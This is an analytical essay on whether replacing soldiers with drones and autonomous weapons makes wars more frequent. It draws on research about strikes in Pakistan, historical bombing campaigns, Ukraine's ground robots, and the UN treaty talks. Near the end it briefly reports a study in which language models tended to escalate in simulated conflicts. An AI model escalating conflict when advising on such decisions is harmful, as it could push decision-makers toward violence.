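All these estimates face the problem that the United States may strike more when it expects more terrorism. Johnston and Sarbahi argue that the exact week of a strike was close to random, because it depended on things like cloud cover, drone availability and officials' schedules. Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, instead used wind, which makes drones harder to fly but should not otherwise affect terrorism. They studied 420 strikes across Pakistan from 2006 to 2016 and attributed 16% of all terrorist attacks, and 2,964 deaths, to the strikes. Other researchers reran a later version of this analysis,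 and most of their checks supported it. But when they allowed for differences between years, they found a much weaker link between wind and strikes, and the method depends on that link.

*The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, a working paper from Royal Holloway, uses cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base to estimate the effect of drone strikes. It reports a large short-run rise in suicide attacks across the country.

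The strikes probably reduced violence near the militants' bases and may have increased attacks elsewhere. The reason for the increase is much less clear. Mahmood and Jetter find signs of growing public anger at the United States in newspaper articles, protests and internet searches. Rigterink points to leaders losing control of their groups, according to Political Science Now's summary of her work, *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*. After a leader's death, attacks often hit civilian and private targets, which leaders tend to avoid, and they increase most among centralised groups.

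Only some of these explanations involve choosing to hurt whoever is within reach. Pakistan's militants also still had soldiers to attack, since they continued to attack government targets. The evidence therefore gives more support to Gartzke's prediction that drones can endanger civilians than to the reason he gives for it.

### Gartzke's historical cases

Gartzke's main precedent is the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War. British and American planners had hoped that precise bombing would avoid another war of trenches and limit deaths of all kinds. When crews could not reliably hit military targets, the air forces turned to massed raids on built-up areas and found reasons to justify them. A government that plans to limit deaths by fighting from a distance can therefore end up killing civilians on a vast scale.

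The Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War does not show that killing civilians works, because Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun it. The bombing was also dangerous for the side doing it, and more than 55,000 members of Britain's Bomber Command died.

Gartzke argues that Japan surrendered because of the mass killing of civilians at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, after the destruction of its forces and industry had failed to persuade its leaders to surrender. Historians disagree about this. Some give at least as much weight to the Soviet Union's declaration of war on 8 August 1945, between the two bombings, which ended Japan's hope of negotiating peace through Moscow. The firebombing of Tokyo in March had already killed roughly 100,000 people without producing a surrender.

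Losing 18 soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu persuaded President Clinton to withdraw, but that is weak evidence of how Americans would have responded to attacks on civilians. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and the United States responded by invading Afghanistan. Killing civilians can create resolve that a government lacked, so an opponent who takes the use of machines as a sign of indifference could make a disastrous mistake.

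Gartzke also writes that "months" of bombing in 1991 failed to get Saddam Hussein out of Kuwait. But the air campaign began on 17 January, less than six weeks before the ground attack on 24 February. Shortly before the ground attack, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan for withdrawal, but the United States rejected its conditions. The bombing had not secured the coalition's terms, though it may have achieved more than Gartzke suggests, and nobody knows what another two months of bombing would have done.

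Kosovo is a harder case for Gartzke's argument. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 and lost nobody in combat. President Slobodan Milošević then withdrew his forces from Kosovo, although much of his army was intact. NATO risked very little and got most of what it wanted without a ground invasion.

Gartzke could reply that Milošević gave in for other reasons, such as losing Russian support and the growing possibility of an invasion. NATO also widened its targets to include bridges, power supplies and a television station, and Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from the bombing. This fits his view that a frustrated attacker shifts to targets closer to civilian life. Still, NATO seems to have demonstrated resolve partly by continuing, as Zegart's argument would predict. Yugoslavia did not attack civilians in NATO countries. Its forces expelled hundreds of thousands of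 Kosovo Albanians during the bombing, but their violence against that population had started earlier.

### When the costs return

The prediction about civilians complicates the claim that machines will make force more frequent. A leader who expects attacks on civilians at home has to count them as a cost of war. If A in the worked example has machines but expects retaliation to add 15 to its costs, its total cost is 20 again. The chance of war then falls from 44% back to 25%, so machines have made war safer for soldiers without making force more usable.

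Gartzke partly anticipates this when he writes that costless war "will tend not to remain costless". Both predictions can come true if leaders underestimate retaliation, if it comes long after the decision to fight, or if someone else suffers it. In Pakistan, militants responded to American strikes largely by killing Pakistanis, whose deaths did much less political damage to an American president than deaths at home would have. Retaliation should therefore restrain leaders less when an opponent can reach only an ally's people than when it can reach the leaders' own voters.

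## The argument in debates on autonomous weapons and AI

People who debate autonomous weapons often fail to distinguish remote control from autonomy. Remote control takes the soldier out of danger, while autonomy also takes over some or all of the operator's work. Gartzke's argument about casualties needs only remote control. If a leader worries less about using force because no pilot can die, it makes little difference whether a pilot in Nevada or a computer on the aircraft picks the target.

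An army could therefore obey a rule that a person must approve every strike and still fight from another continent. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about casualties in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They expect a greater risk of conflict even under strict human control, as long as machines replace people on the battlefield.

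### What autonomy adds

Remote control saves soldiers' lives, but it doesn't necessarily save labour. An army running 10,000 machines around the clock, with one operator per machine in each of three shifts, would need 30,000 operators. If autonomy let each operator supervise 20 machines, the army would need only 1,500. Autonomy could therefore let a state fight from a distance on a much larger scale.

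Autonomy also lets a machine keep working without a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list speed, cost and resistance to jamming as the main reasons for making weapons more autonomous. A rule requiring human approval would limit this advantage, because a machine that has lost its link cannot receive approval. Such a rule might limit how many machines an army could use and where, but it would not put soldiers back in danger.

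Human approval may also mean little in practice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop" used to imply hands-on control, but increasingly describes someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

Autonomy probably matters most on the ground. A drone flies through mostly empty sky, while a ground robot has to get around rubble, doors and parked cars, often among civilians. Someone operating the robot through a camera has to make many small decisions that a soldier on the spot would make without thinking.

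### Ground forces and occupation

Gartzke expects ground forces to gain most from automation. Armed forces have long used expensive machines to fight in the air and at sea, but he points out that bombers and submarines are poor at crowd control. An occupier needs people to patrol streets and staff checkpoints. Gartzke thinks the cost of this labour helped end European colonialism, after which powerful states often relied on local dictators instead.

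Cheap ground robots could do much of the routine work, and a state might even "dial in" an occupation from afar. Gartzke's example is Israel, which has used remotely controlled systems to patrol its borders. But a border is an easy case because hardly anyone is supposed to be there. In an occupied city, a robot would have to tell a shopper from an attacker, and someone would still have to win the cooperation of local officials and informants.

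Autonomy therefore matters much more to the conclusion about occupation than to the conclusion about casualties. If every robot on patrol needs its own operator, the occupier protects its soldiers but still has to pay nearly as many people.

Cheaper occupation also doesn't make territory more valuable to rich states that would rather trade for what they need. Gartzke expects occupation to revive mainly where a state has some other reason to hold land, such as plundering its resources or keeping them from a rival.

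### Ground robots in Ukraine

By late 2026, Ukraine was using ground robots on a large scale, mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. They carried out 7,511 such missions in January and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). A battalion commander said robots handled about 80% of frontline logistics for one army corps (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*).

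These are dangerous jobs, so the robots have probably saved many lives. But supply runs differ from infantry combat, and the number of missions doesn't show how many soldiers have left the front. In February, Livingstone (2026) went further in *We don’t have infantry*, describing a front line "increasingly held by machines".

Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Ukraine has also tried an attack without infantry, which Russian drones defeated. He thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack may succeed. The attack is about as close as anyone has come to the two-sided automated war Gartzke describes, and it fits his view that a side that loses only machines can build more and try again.

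Russia uses ground robots too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, but its General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Ukraine also says these losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs, which would put soldiers back in danger when the robots run out.

The number of robots seems to have grown faster than their autonomy. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. But troops had scanned the route beforehand, and the robot still had a crew, who watched for mines and Russian drones.

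Ukraine has good reason to replace scarce soldiers with machines, as Gartzke's economic argument predicts. But because Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, its experience provides little evidence on whether robots would make a state more willing to start a war, or whether they could control a hostile city.

### Repression at home

If machines make it easier to control people abroad, a government can also use them on its own citizens. Gartzke ends his essay with this possibility, which he calls "highly speculative". He argues that democracy arose partly because coercing a large population became difficult, while governing by consent was easy. Factory owners also needed workers. If machines can fight and build more machines, rulers need the public's consent and labour less.

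A government that relies on people to repress a protest has to worry that they will refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Autonomy matters more than remote control here because a remotely controlled force would still need many operators, some of whom might refuse, while an autonomous force might need only a small, loyal staff. Requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would help only if a government bent on repression obeyed the rule.

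The economic half of the argument resembles an old debate about oil. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that states rich in oil tend to be less democratic, perhaps because their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Researchers disagree about what happens when oil makes governments need their citizens less, so it is hard to be confident about what would happen if robots did the same.

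### How AI researchers use the claim

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write mainly for machine-learning researchers. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. Even then, they argue, an attacker would lose fewer of its own people, so an offensive war would do its leaders less political damage. A strong state could attack a weak one with less opposition at home, and rival powers would have more small clashes that might grow into larger wars.

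They don't cite Gartzke but independently reach several of his conclusions. They expect weaker opponents to turn to terrorism and attacks on civilians, and they warn that machines could threaten representative government. They leave out his claim that fighting will settle less. They mention "endless war" because voters might tolerate it, whereas Gartzke thinks the two sides would keep fighting because they would learn too little about each other's resolve. Without his explanation, they have no answer to the objection that robot wars might be frequent but short.

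Their first recommendation is that states not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield. Manufacturers would not design weapons to operate without friendly soldiers nearby, and armies would not form all-machine combat units. The proposal follows from their argument about casualties. But they also say that strong human control over the weapons would do much to ensure this presence. That seems mistaken, since the person in control could be thousands of kilometres away.

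They don't specify how many soldiers would be enough. In the earlier example, machines cut state A's cost of war from 20 to 5 and raised the chance of war from 25% to 44%. If a rule about human presence raised the cost to 12.5, the chance of war would fall to about 34%. A handful of soldiers in a well-protected command post would have much less effect.

Writers on catastrophic risks from AI also make this claim, often describing leaders who no longer have to face body bags coming home. In the better versions, they acknowledge that remote-controlled weapons already offer this advantage, and argue that autonomy would extend it by removing the need for operators and radio links. But they still tend to assume that casualties are what turns the public against a war. Reifler and colleagues found that expected success matters more, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

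Grey and Segerie make the claim sound better established than it is. They write that "studies suggest" countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can use autonomous systems instead of troops, but in that paragraph they cite only Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose position paper does not test the claim. That paper cites a 2011 paper from the US Marine Corps University on ground robots in irregular warfare, and a 2023 think-tank report on Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines.

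Elsewhere in their discussion of autonomous weapons, Grey and Segerie mention an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who gave language models decisions to make in simulated conflicts and found that the models tended to escalate. But that concerns the advice an AI gives, not how leaders behave when their soldiers are safe.

The closest studies are those on drones by Walsh and Schulzke and by Lin-Greenberg. They mostly asked Americans about remotely piloted aircraft in imagined crises, so they tested neither autonomous weapons nor how countries behave. They are still relevant because the casualty argument already applies to remotely controlled weapons. But their support is modest and limited to drones, which anyone citing them on autonomous weapons should make clear.

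### Is it wrong to expose soldiers in order to restrain leaders?

Even if casualties restrain leaders, it doesn't follow that a state should keep its soldiers in danger. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, make this objection in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They think the argument treats soldiers as hostages for their leaders' good behaviour. They also point out that it would count against anything that makes war safer for soldiers, including remotely piloted drones.

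In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues more generally that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve something that safer means cannot. If a drone can do a justified job as well as a piloted aircraft, a commander therefore has a duty to send the drone. Strawser thinks the worry that drones will make unjust wars easier is too uncertain to justify endangering soldiers who are fighting a just war now. He defends weapons that people control and does not extend the argument to autonomous ones.

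One reply is that additional wars could kill more people than the machines save. Suppose a war kills 1,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 9,000 other people, and machines would save all 1,000 soldiers. Deaths per war would fall by 10%, so about 11% more wars of the same kind would cancel the benefit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make this point without numbers. The reply is serious, but it depends on how much more frequent wars become, which nobody has measured well.

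Soldiers may also do something useful that machines can't, in which case Strawser's principle allows putting them at risk. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that troops on the ground can show a commitment to the laws of war and make an occupation more humane. Having fewer people present also means fewer witnesses to war crimes. On this view, soldiers are sent because they do part of the job better than machines, and the restraint on their leaders is a side effect.

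A state could also restrain its leaders without endangering anyone, by requiring a vote in the legislature before a campaign of remote strikes, or a special tax to pay for it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose detailed public reports on autonomous weapons and independent observers in their command centres. Such measures seem the best reply, although a public report may restrain a leader much less than soldiers' deaths would.

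Anderson, Waxman and Strawser give good reasons not to put soldiers at risk purely to restrain the use of force. Their objection is to that remedy, so Gartzke could accept all of it and still be right that making soldiers safer leads to more frequent use of force.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also recognise that an aggressive power might refuse to adopt the remedy. They concede that if that power built autonomous forces that nothing else could stop, other states might have to build them too.

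### The UN talks

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have argued from early on that these weapons make war easier. Human Rights Watch made this argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012) and also warned that the weapons would shift the burden of war onto civilians. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, the UN General Assembly listed a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns. But governments have focused much more on human control, legal responsibility and the protection of civilians during attacks.

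The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, a week-long conference there ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for negotiators to finish a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

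Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations at the UN talks and that the parties will keep talking until 2028. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this weak agreement to American as well as Russian opposition.

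A binding treaty might have limited how widely states could use autonomous weapons and made it harder for a small staff to repress people. It would probably have done little to address the casualty argument unless it also covered remotely controlled weapons, which armies already own in large numbers and show no sign of giving up.
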